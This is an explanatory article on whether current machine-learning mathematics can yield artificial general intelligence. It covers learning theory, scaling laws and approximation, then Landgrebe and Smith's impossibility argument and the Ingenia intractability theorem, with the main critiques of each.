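# Whether artificial general intelligence can be built with current mathematical methods

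## Learning from data, approximation and error

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at about human level, though definitions vary. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the mathematical methods behind today's AI can produce one. Those methods fit mathematical functions to large collections of examples. The resulting functions are approximations, which give answers that are close to right, or right with high probability. Some critics hold that no such function could match a human mind, or that finding one would take impossible amounts of data or computation. Others object that being right on average is too weak a standard for reasoning. Defenders answer that people make mistakes too, that the impossibility theorems prove less than their authors claim, and that a separate check can catch many of the errors.

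### How a model learns from examples

A neural network, the kind of model behind almost all current AI, is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. To fit the network, a developer first chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is for one example (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*). For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the loss is large when the model confidently predicts a different word. The training program then uses gradient descent to reduce the total loss over the examples. It calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that total, moves each parameter slightly in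 the direction that lowers it, and repeats these steps many times.

Developers minimize loss on the training examples in order to get a low expected loss, which is the average loss over all the cases that the source of the examples could produce, weighted by how often each case occurs. That pattern of frequencies is called the distribution. Nobody has all the cases, so developers estimate the expected loss from the average over a sample, as pollsters estimate public opinion. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the gap between the two averages is of order 1/√n for any model fixed in advance, where n is the number of examples. In practice, an error rate measured on 100 cases is typically off by up to five percentage points, and one measured on 10,000 cases by up to half a point.

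Training complicates matters because it does not fix the model in advance. It searches a vast number of candidates and keeps one that did well on the sample, and some candidates do well by luck. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, restate a textbook bound that corrects for the search. Before looking at any data, give every candidate model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

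expected error − error on the sample ≤ √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of examples and errors run from 0 to 1. One natural choice gives more weight to models with short descriptions, so that a model with a 1,000-bit description gets a weight of 2 to the power −1,000. With a million examples and δ at 1 percent, its expected error exceeds its error on the sample by at most about 2 percentage points. With 10,000 examples the bound is a much less useful 19 points. The weights make explicit what every learner has in some form, an inductive bias: built-in preferences that make it favour some patterns over others that fit the same data.

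The guarantees are loose for real language models. In a typical example from Finzi and colleagues, even their sharper bound allows the expected loss to exceed a training loss of around 2 by about 1.8. Experiments show a far smaller gap, so the theory explains only part of the models' success.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a lamp has two switches, and a learner has to predict from their positions whether the lamp will light. In 90 percent of trials, the lamp lights when exactly one switch is up and stays dark otherwise. In the other 10 percent it does the opposite, and the switch positions can't be used to tell which trials these are. All four combinations of switch positions occur equally often.

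Even someone who knows the rule gets 10 percent of trials wrong. This is irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor makes because the available information does not determine the answer.

A model may also be too limited to express the rule. A linear model multiplies each switch position by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold can reproduce the "exactly one" rule. At best, the model gives the right answer for three of the four combinations of switch positions. Its error rate is then 30 percent, however much data it is trained on.

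Even a model that can express the rule makes more errors when it has too little data. Suppose a model is trained on one trial per position and predicts the same outcome each time. The training data will occasionally include one of the lamp's lapses, and the model's error rate on new trials averages 18 percent. With three trials per position and a majority vote, the rate falls to about 12 percent, and with more data it approaches 10 percent.

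Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. If the training records contain no trial with both switches up, the rule "lit when at least one switch is up" fits them as well as the true rule does, and only the learner's inductive bias determines which one it picks. A learner that picks the wrong rule errs in only 10 percent of new trials from the original distribution. If people then start putting both switches up half the time, its error rate rises to 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. The polling argument is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because it requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

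Real networks show this dependence on the training distribution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained transformers (the network design behind nearly all language models) on simple reasoning problems. The models answered perfectly on new problems from the training distribution but dropped to chance on problems from another one. György and colleagues therefore argue for exact learning, in which a rule has to hold for every valid input. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that human life never supplies the fixed distribution that the guarantee requires.

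How much error is irreducible depends on what information the predictor has. If the lamp malfunctions because a loose wire fails in the cold, adding a temperature reading would lower the 10 percent floor, perhaps to zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorts tasks by whether they have such a floor and whether more information could remove it. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code have no floor, because the input determines what counts as correct. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have a floor that documents or further tests could remove. Creative writing has a permanent floor, because readers differ on what is right. Irreducible error therefore gives no reason to expect mistakes in mathematics.

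For language models, researchers estimate the size of the different parts by fitting curves to many training runs. The best-known curve comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, who trained more than 400 models and then used the results to choose the size and training data of a larger one, Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to 240 of the data points and obtained

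loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The constant estimates the irreducible part, the N term the cost of a limited model and the D term the cost of limited data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens for each, the last two terms come to roughly 0.08 apiece, so more than nine tenths of the remaining loss would be irreducible. Distribution shift has no term at all, because the formula describes loss on text from the same source.

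The constant, which is the floor on loss, is uncertain because nobody has measured it and estimates depend on the curve used. Hoffmann and colleagues had put it at 1.6934. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, while Kimi-K2-Base, the best open model in its comparison, scores 0.638. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits a curve of another shape and gets a floor near zero. It attributes this to almost every long stretch of code occurring only once in the training data and so having only one continuation there. This argument seems weak, because a continuation that occurred once may still have been one of many that were possible. A floor on loss is also not a floor on wrong answers, because next-word loss also penalises a model for not guessing which of several equally good phrasings a writer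 happened to choose.

### The universal approximation theorem

The linear model failed on the lamp because it could not express the rule. Neural networks largely avoid this problem. George Cybenko published the universal approximation theorem in 1989, and others soon extended it. For any continuous function (one without jumps) on a bounded range of inputs that includes its edges, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within that margin over the whole range. Halverson explains that one unit can imitate a step from 0 to 1, the difference between two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights approximate any such curve, much as narrow bars do in a bar chart. A similar theorem holds for transformers, which take sequences as inputs.

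The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network's error can be made as small as anyone likes, but not zero. A small error may be harmless in a yes-or-no answer, where 0.98 rounds to 1, but it may matter in a quantity that feeds into thousands of further calculations. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) points out that the theorem does not give the number of units needed. It also does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right parameters, or that a network trained on finite data will do well on new cases. The transformers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could represent the rule but failed to learn it.

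The theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. According to *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), a network's output there is often arbitrary and may continue in a straight line or grow without limit. For example, a network fitted to a few periods of a sine wave can match them closely, then continue in a straight line where the wave turns back.

Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem applies only if there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour is such a function. They nevertheless agree with their opponents that representational capacity is not the limiting factor.

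A transformer's capacity is limited in one respect, because it performs a fixed number of successive steps for each token it produces. Halverson notes that this provably puts inherently sequential problems beyond a single pass. If the model generates intermediate results and uses them as input, it can perform more steps, and the range of problems it can in principle solve grows with the length of those results. A proof about the limits of a single pass may therefore not apply to a model that generates long intermediate results.

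### The methods in use in late 2026

Most leading systems now work through problems at length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns to predict text and other material. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises poor ones. The rewards may reflect human preferences. In mathematics and coding, they can come from automatically checking the model's answer against a known one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) places this method at the core of most recent progress on reasoning tests.

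Training of this kind yields models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The Safety Report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that ends up ground and then drowned. A model without such reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Since January 2025, according to the same report, gains have come increasingly from these later stages of training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone. OpenAI still lists pretraining beside reinforcement learning and alignment among its big bets in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of one of the strongest current models.

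The last ingredient is tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs programs or searches for it, and feeds back the results.

The same statistical analysis mostly applies to reinforcement learning. Training maximizes reward instead of minimizing loss, but the target is still an average over some distribution of problems, and all four sources of error remain. Adding tools changes the analysis more, because calculators and proof checkers are exact. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Anyone who argues that current methods cannot reach general intelligence has to specify whether they mean the trained network alone or the network together with such programs.

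### Five meanings of "cannot"

The word "cannot" needs the same care. Guerzhoy (*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, 2026) restates well-known arguments against language models in the terms of the theory of computation and finds five different claims among them.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts about human-level language | An argument that Guerzhoy places here |
|---|---|---|
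| Not computable | No algorithm produces it, even with unlimited time and memory | The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Not tractable | Algorithms exist, but their running time grows too fast with the size of the problem | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out what each change leaves unaffected |
| Not learnable | An efficient algorithm exists, but a language model cannot acquire it from a feasible amount of data | The computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world |
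| Not representable | No setting of the model's parameters produces it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison of language models to tables of word sequences |
| Not a computational matter | Computation is the wrong kind of thing to produce it | The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

Some claims about representation have been proved. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that single-layer networks cannot express certain functions, the standard example being the lamp's "exactly one" rule. Most of the arguments in the table have no comparable proof. Even those that Guerzhoy could state precisely are still far from proved, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough or because results about the hardest cases do not carry over to typical ones.

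Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments reduce to claims about learnability, including some that sound stronger. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained on text alone could. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about what can be learned from text, although it sounds like a limit on what such a model could ever do. The larger GPT-3 soon did the arithmetic.

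The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy interprets critics' claims. When a critic asserts that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy treats this by default as a claim about learnability, because universal approximation makes nearly any mechanism representable. A critic who meant something else could object, but the default is reasonable. It also affects what counts as evidence. No amount of data will help with a task that is not computable, but what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data depends on the model, the data and the computing budget, all of which have changed quickly.

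Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible because, they argue, nobody, human or machine, can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions that describe a mind. This puts their argument closer to the learnability row of the table than to the first row, since they do not claim that the workings of a mind would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

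## The argument that no mathematics can model a human mind

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, published their case against AGI, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They claim that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone those of a person. As materialists, they hold that everything in the mind obeys the laws of physics, and they deny only that the mind can be modelled.

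In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book, introduced by *In Our Own Image* (2024). In his contribution, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport answers the argument premise by premise.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the reasoning of Landgrebe and Smith is this:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
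2. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
3. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
4. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it behaves.
5. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
6. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
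7. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most of the dispute is about step 3, the claim that emulation is the only route to artificial general intelligence, and step 5, which rules out mathematical models of the mind.

Their definition of AGI makes step 3 harder to defend than it looks. An AI qualifies if its intelligence equals or exceeds a human being's, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The second criterion concerns only the machine's results, not how it achieves them.

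They use "impossible" mainly to mean mathematically impossible, as with the halting problem (no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop), rather than merely beyond today's technology. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. New mathematics could make AGI possible, they say, only if it brought discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus, and only if Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg were wrong to conclude that no such advance will ever come.

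On this view, faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody already has. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith apply this point to the objection that a universal quantum computer could simulate a brain because it can simulate any finite physical system, a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict an open environment.

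The point about the particles is strong, since nobody could take such a measurement. The point about prediction weakens the case. An exact simulation of a person's brain would be as intelligent as that person, who can't predict an open environment either. If so, human-level intelligence does not require that kind of prediction.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can describe. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features that the book assigns to complex systems. Their elements and boundaries change over time, and different kinds of element interact in different ways. Several fundamental forces act at the same time. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its interface with its surroundings keeps shifting.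 Small initial differences can grow large, which mathematicians call chaos. The argument against machine learning depends mainly on the seventh feature, non-ergodicity.

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a process that is not ergodic with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 90 percent of their starting wealth, a loss of about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible histories is about 131 times the starting wealth, because a few histories end in enormous gains, while a typical player has about half a percent of their starting wealth left.

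The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their argument then depends on that lack of regularity, which they must show separately because non-ergodicity alone does not imply it.

Their argument about learning has the same gap. They argue that because human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, distribution shift is unavoidable and good results in training do not guarantee good results afterward. This does not follow, as a simple example shows. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. Any one coin's long-run share of heads is 90 or 10 percent, while the average over many draws is 50 percent,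 so the process is non-ergodic. A learner trained on many such sequences can still do well on a new one. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin is the first kind, and the learner can predict heads next with about 90 percent confidence.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a stronger claim, that people keep producing situations to which no past pattern applies. They make it most explicitly about language. In their book, they write of conversation that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material", a passage Rapaport singles out as crucial. Their earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argues that dialogue varies as much as human culture and behaviour as a whole, so no collection of examples could ever be large enough. It also argues that much of what speakers mean is implicit and missing from recordings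 of their words.

Learning does not require examples of every possible conversation, which no data set could contain. A child who has learned to add has seen only a tiny fraction of all sums. Whether a sample is large enough depends on how much regularity the cases share and whether the learner's inductive bias suits that regularity. The point about implicit meaning is harder to dismiss, because more text of the same kind may not supply what speakers leave out.

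Their other technical term is "non-Markovian". In a Markov process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. Dialogue is non-Markovian because a remark may depend on something said an hour earlier or on a shared childhood. The 2019 paper counts the global climate system among such processes and says that all of them elude mathematical modelling. However, a modeller can often handle this by including the relevant history in the present state. Language models do something similar when they base each word on thousands of preceding ones. This helps only with history in the model's input, which can include the remark from an hour ago but usually not the childhood.

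### How quickly errors grow

The book also claims that approximations of complex systems must fail because their results "will deviate exponentially from reality", as Rapaport quotes it. For chaotic systems, this claim has a sound mathematical basis. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops any whole part. Each doubling also doubles any error in the number. If the starting value is wrong by one millionth, the error is about a thousandth after ten steps. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 1,048,576 and is as large as the whole range of possible values, so the forecast is worthless.

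Better measurement helps very little. An instrument a thousand times more precise cuts the starting error to one billionth, and the error then takes about 30 steps to reach size one, ten more than before. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more. No computer can get around this, because the missing information is in the starting value.

The exponential in the passage describes the growth of an error, not of a running time, so unlimited computing power would not change it. Rapaport misses this. He takes the passage to suggest that complete models of complex systems belong to NP, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but may not be able to find quickly, and he replies that some cases of hard problems are easy.

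Two other facts about the doubling rule count against Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion. First, although nobody can predict its 50th value from a measurement accurate to one millionth, half of its values fall below 0.5 in the long run for almost every starting number. The rule is both chaotic and ergodic, and its overall pattern is easy to learn even though its individual path is not. Second, errors grow only between measurements, so someone who measures the current value to within one millionth every five steps never works with an error above 32 millionths.

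Simon also questions whether the brain is chaotic enough for the claim to apply. Neuroscientists disagree about how much chaos a healthy brain contains, and some evidence suggests it operates at or near a critical point between order and disorder. Simon adds that engineers often find good approximations when they have a strong enough reason to look. For example, NASA hit a small asteroid with its DART spacecraft in 2022, even though the equations for three bodies attracting one another have no general exact solution.

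### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather is a good test of whether useful action requires long-range prediction, because the atmosphere is chaotic and Landgrebe and Smith use the comparison themselves. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they write that computers can at best partially emulate the human mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

Small errors in a weather forecaster's estimate of the state of the atmosphere grow exponentially, doubling about every day or two, and forecasts for particular days lose nearly all their value after about two weeks. As this exponential growth would suggest, progress has been slow. Over recent decades, better observations, models and computers have together added roughly one day of useful range per decade.

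Until recently, all the leading weather forecasts came from programs that solve equations for how air moves. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regular use of AIFS, a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather. The centre reported that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent. The US agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a learned global model that uses about 0.3 percent of the computing power of its physics-based model. By early 2026, both agencies were issuing daily forecasts from learned and physics-based models.

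None of these models can predict beyond the two-week horizon, but forecasts for the next few days are enough for ships to change course and towns to evacuate. Forecasters also start again from new observations several times a day. As Simon argues, people have no better way of coping with hurricanes than these imperfect models. If acting on them counts as coping, then coping does not require the predictive models that Landgrebe and Smith demand. Otherwise, people can't cope with hurricanes either, and it makes no sense to require it of a machine.

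Weather forecasting also partly supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Learned models have done worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which lie outside their training data. Their success also depends partly on known physics, because they learned from reconstructions of past weather that scientists made with a physics-based model. No comparable equations exist for a brain. A person may also react to what a machine has just said, whereas the atmosphere does not react to a forecast.

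The test therefore refutes the general claim that approximations of complex systems must fail, at least if failing means being useless. It does not settle whether a good enough approximation of human abilities exists.

### "No known method" and "no possible method"

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that no such method could exist. He says their conclusion requires the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. For instance, Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that the central nervous system is impossible to model "using any existing form of mathematics", which leaves open whether future mathematics could model it.

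Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but say that leaders in the field have ruled out the mathematical revolution that complex systems would require. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. People before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus, and the failure of two great physicists to find a method does not show that nobody will.

Rapaport thinks the book lacks a proof of the kind that exists for the halting problem. Such a proof would assume that an adequate model of a complex system exists and derive a contradiction. The book instead examines known kinds of model and research projects and explains why each falls short. A survey like this can be persuasive, but it can't cover methods that nobody has thought of. Rapaport suspects that it misses some known ones too. In one passage the book says there are three types of computable logic,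 and he names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for some 40 years.

He also notices that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. Under that definition, step 5 is true by definition, but step 6 requires showing that the brain cannot be modelled that well, and its complexity in the ordinary sense does not show this. If complex systems are instead defined by the seven features, step 6 is plausible, but step 5 requires a proof that no system with those features can have an adequate model.

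In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, even with the help of learning algorithms. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about what people can invent, whereas the comparison with the halting problem implied a theorem.

### Emulating a brain and simulating what it does

Even if nobody can ever model a brain, that rules out AGI only if AGI requires such a model. Rapaport argues that it doesn't, by distinguishing simulation from emulation. In his terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by any method. It emulates the other if it also works in the same way, for example by following the same algorithm. Two programs that alphabetize a list of names by different methods simulate each other, but neither emulates the other.

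Rapaport argues that most AI researchers aim at simulation. An AGI doesn't have to match a particular person, because human abilities cover a range and it only has to fall somewhere within it. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still do not understand feathers.

The book defines emulation as imitating the behaviour of one thing using another, which could mean either just producing similar behaviour or reproducing the workings of a brain. In the first sense, step 3 is almost true by definition, but step 4 looks false, because a machine can behave like a competent person without predicting what any actual brain will do. In the second, step 4 is plausible, but step 3 is an unproved claim that intelligence can arise in only one way.

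Simon makes a similar argument about hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a storm now at sea will reach land, but they can build models that produce hurricanes with the typical structure and behaviour of real ones. Copying a particular person's mind into software might require the precision of an exact forecast, but building an AGI would require only that the model have the typical structure and behaviour of a mind.

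Landgrebe and Smith could argue instead that only a complex system can be intelligent, so a machine would itself need the seven features. Simon doubts this too, since the goal is to match people's intelligence, not their complexity. He adds that digital systems can show many of the features. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, produces elaborate and changing structures, and a neural network can behave chaotically during training. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only imitate some of the output of complex systems and remain logic systems underneath. That is a fair description of the programs, but it matters to AGI only if intelligence depends on the kind of system that produces the output, which is the point in dispute.

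### Acting on partial models

The rest of Rapaport's reply concerns how good a model has to be. The book says self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers are not that reliable, and argues that self-driving cars need only have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if some of their accidents are of new kinds. The book also says that inadequate models may miss a pun or answer a cry for help with a routine question, but people make both mistakes too.

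Rapaport goes further and suggests that a partial model may be necessary as well as sufficient. He draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model leaves things out and that thinking works only because of these omissions. Someone who tried to take account of every detail of a situation would never act. A balloonist who had to follow every atom of gas would be worse off than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure. On this view, the gap between model and world that Landgrebe and Smith treat as fatal helps make intelligent action possible.

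Landgrebe and Smith deny that they required models to be perfect. They say their claim is that nobody has any idea how to model a complex system's intelligence at any level of exactness, and they give the example of a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. This denial is hard to reconcile with the book's statement that for an AGI doing complex tasks in natural environments, "inexact predictions are insufficient", or with their acceptance that partial models of complex systems exist. They describe language models as partial models that computers can run, for instance to produce mostly correct syntax. If some partial models work, a general argument about complexity does not establish how much of human ability such models can cover.

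None of this shows that current methods are enough, and Rapaport thinks that statistical learning alone will probably fall short. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do. The other approaches he suggests include combining learned models with explicitly programmed common sense, and raising a machine in human society, much as people raise children.

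### The language models that came after the book

Language models are the closest thing to a direct test of the argument, because Landgrebe and Smith made dialogue the decisive ability. In 2019, they set aside whether machines could be conscious and asked only whether they could interpret complex texts and converse with people. They called this ability a necessary condition for AGI and said that nothing close to it existed. In their book, they added that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Two years after the book, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably does generate such responses, though he thinks it does not understand what it produces.

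Landgrebe and Smith do not accept the success of chatbots as evidence against their argument. They maintain that ChatGPT is narrow AI with an unusually large repertoire, since it can respond only within the range of its training material. In their 2023 paper, they argue that such models capture statistical relationships between symbols but not what people mean by them. When an input is rare or absent in the training data, they say, the model produces hallucinations, such as invented journal articles or Swiss valleys.

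Much of this concerns understanding, which is a different issue from the one they raised in 2019. A system might understand nothing and still do most kinds of intellectual work. The lack of understanding matters to the argument about AGI only if it affects what the system can do.

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics and new material on practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how behind everyday action. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith say that machines can never acquire this know-how because nobody could ever supply the relevant training data. They grant that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. They attribute high test scores largely to test questions that leaked into the training data,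 but concede that a flawed test does not show that a model lacks the ability.

Landgrebe and Smith end the essay with a testable prediction. They expect tests on constantly renewed material, which developers have had no chance to train on, to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Read literally, this is already false, because almost any request of a few dozen words is a sequence that nobody has written before, and language models routinely answer such requests sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situation rather than new wordings of familiar ones. Researchers can measure how far a model can go beyond its training data before it fails, and the answer may differ from one model to the next.

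## The argument that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could ever write down a model of the mind. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors accept that some program could behave as people do, but argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), offers a mathematical proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and is at best a "decoy".

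### The task that Dr. Ingenia faces

The theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia can collect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it.

Van Rooij and colleagues encode each situation as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how much detail a situation contains. A behaviour is another such string. The set B contains all possible behaviours, and its subset B_s contains those that count as human-like in situation s. If a stranger asks for the time, "ten past four" and "sorry, I have no watch" both belong to B_s, but almost no other strings do. The examples come from a distribution D, which describes the situations people meet and what they do in them.

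The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is this. Given a way to draw examples from D and a limit K on the length of a program, find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the same probability for a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The other quantity, δ(n), is the probability that the engineer's method produces such a program.

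Both ε and δ can be tiny. They only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed power d once n is large enough. For situations of 1,000 bits and a power of 2, each could be one in a million. If every situation allowed two behaviours and only one of them was human-like, a program that chose correctly 50.0001 percent of the time would be accurate enough. The engineer's method would need only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

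Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows in advance that a suitable program exists. Real developers, who train on text collected from the internet, have none of these advantages, so if Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, theirs should be even harder.

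The argument is forceful because it sets a low bar, which is to do slightly better than guessing. If no feasible method can reliably meet that bar, then none can reliably produce even a good enough model of a person. Critics therefore cannot answer this proof by saying that an AGI does not need an exact model, as they could answer Landgrebe and Smith.

### The proof

A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in its size. For a situation of n = 100 bits, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2^n steps would take a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years, and each further bit would double the time.

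Van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, a standard technique in computer science, to argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable. They show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already have reason to think intractable.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example pairs a string x of n bits with a single bit y. The solver also gets a length limit k and a promise that the examples fit one of two descriptions:

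- **Perfect:** some fast program of length at most k gives the right y every time.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, fast or slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to say which description is true. One allows perfect prediction and the other allows almost none. With strings of 10,000 bits and c equal to one half, the margin over guessing in the chance case is about one part in 10^30. Telling the two cases apart is still difficult, because failing to find a good program doesn't prove that none exists, and the number of programs to search roughly doubles with every bit added to the length limit. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

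Now suppose that somebody had a fast learning method M that always solved AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Give M the examples, treating each x as a situation and the matching y as the only human-like behaviour, and set the length limit K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples and count how often it is right. Detecting an advantage of one percentage point over guessing takes some tens of thousands of examples.
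3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds in only one run out of 100, then 500 runs leave less than a 1 percent chance that all of them failed.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats guessing, and "chance" if it does not.

This procedure almost always gives the right answer. In the perfect case a suitable program exists, so M eventually returns one that beats guessing by a measurable margin, while in the chance case no program within the length limit can do so. Requiring only a small margin is enough to tell the cases apart, because even 1/n², which is one in 100 million for strings of 10,000 bits, is far larger than one in 10^30.

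Every step is fast if M is fast. So if M existed, a fast algorithm that makes some random choices could solve every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, M does not exist either.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy, whose taxonomy of sceptical arguments appeared in 2026, had already published a rebuttal of this proof, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes during the proof, but does not dispute Hirahara's result or the logic of the reduction. The rebuttal later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem.

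When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, the distribution D describes human behaviour. In step 1 of the reduction, however, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and it need not have anything to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on examples from that distribution. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

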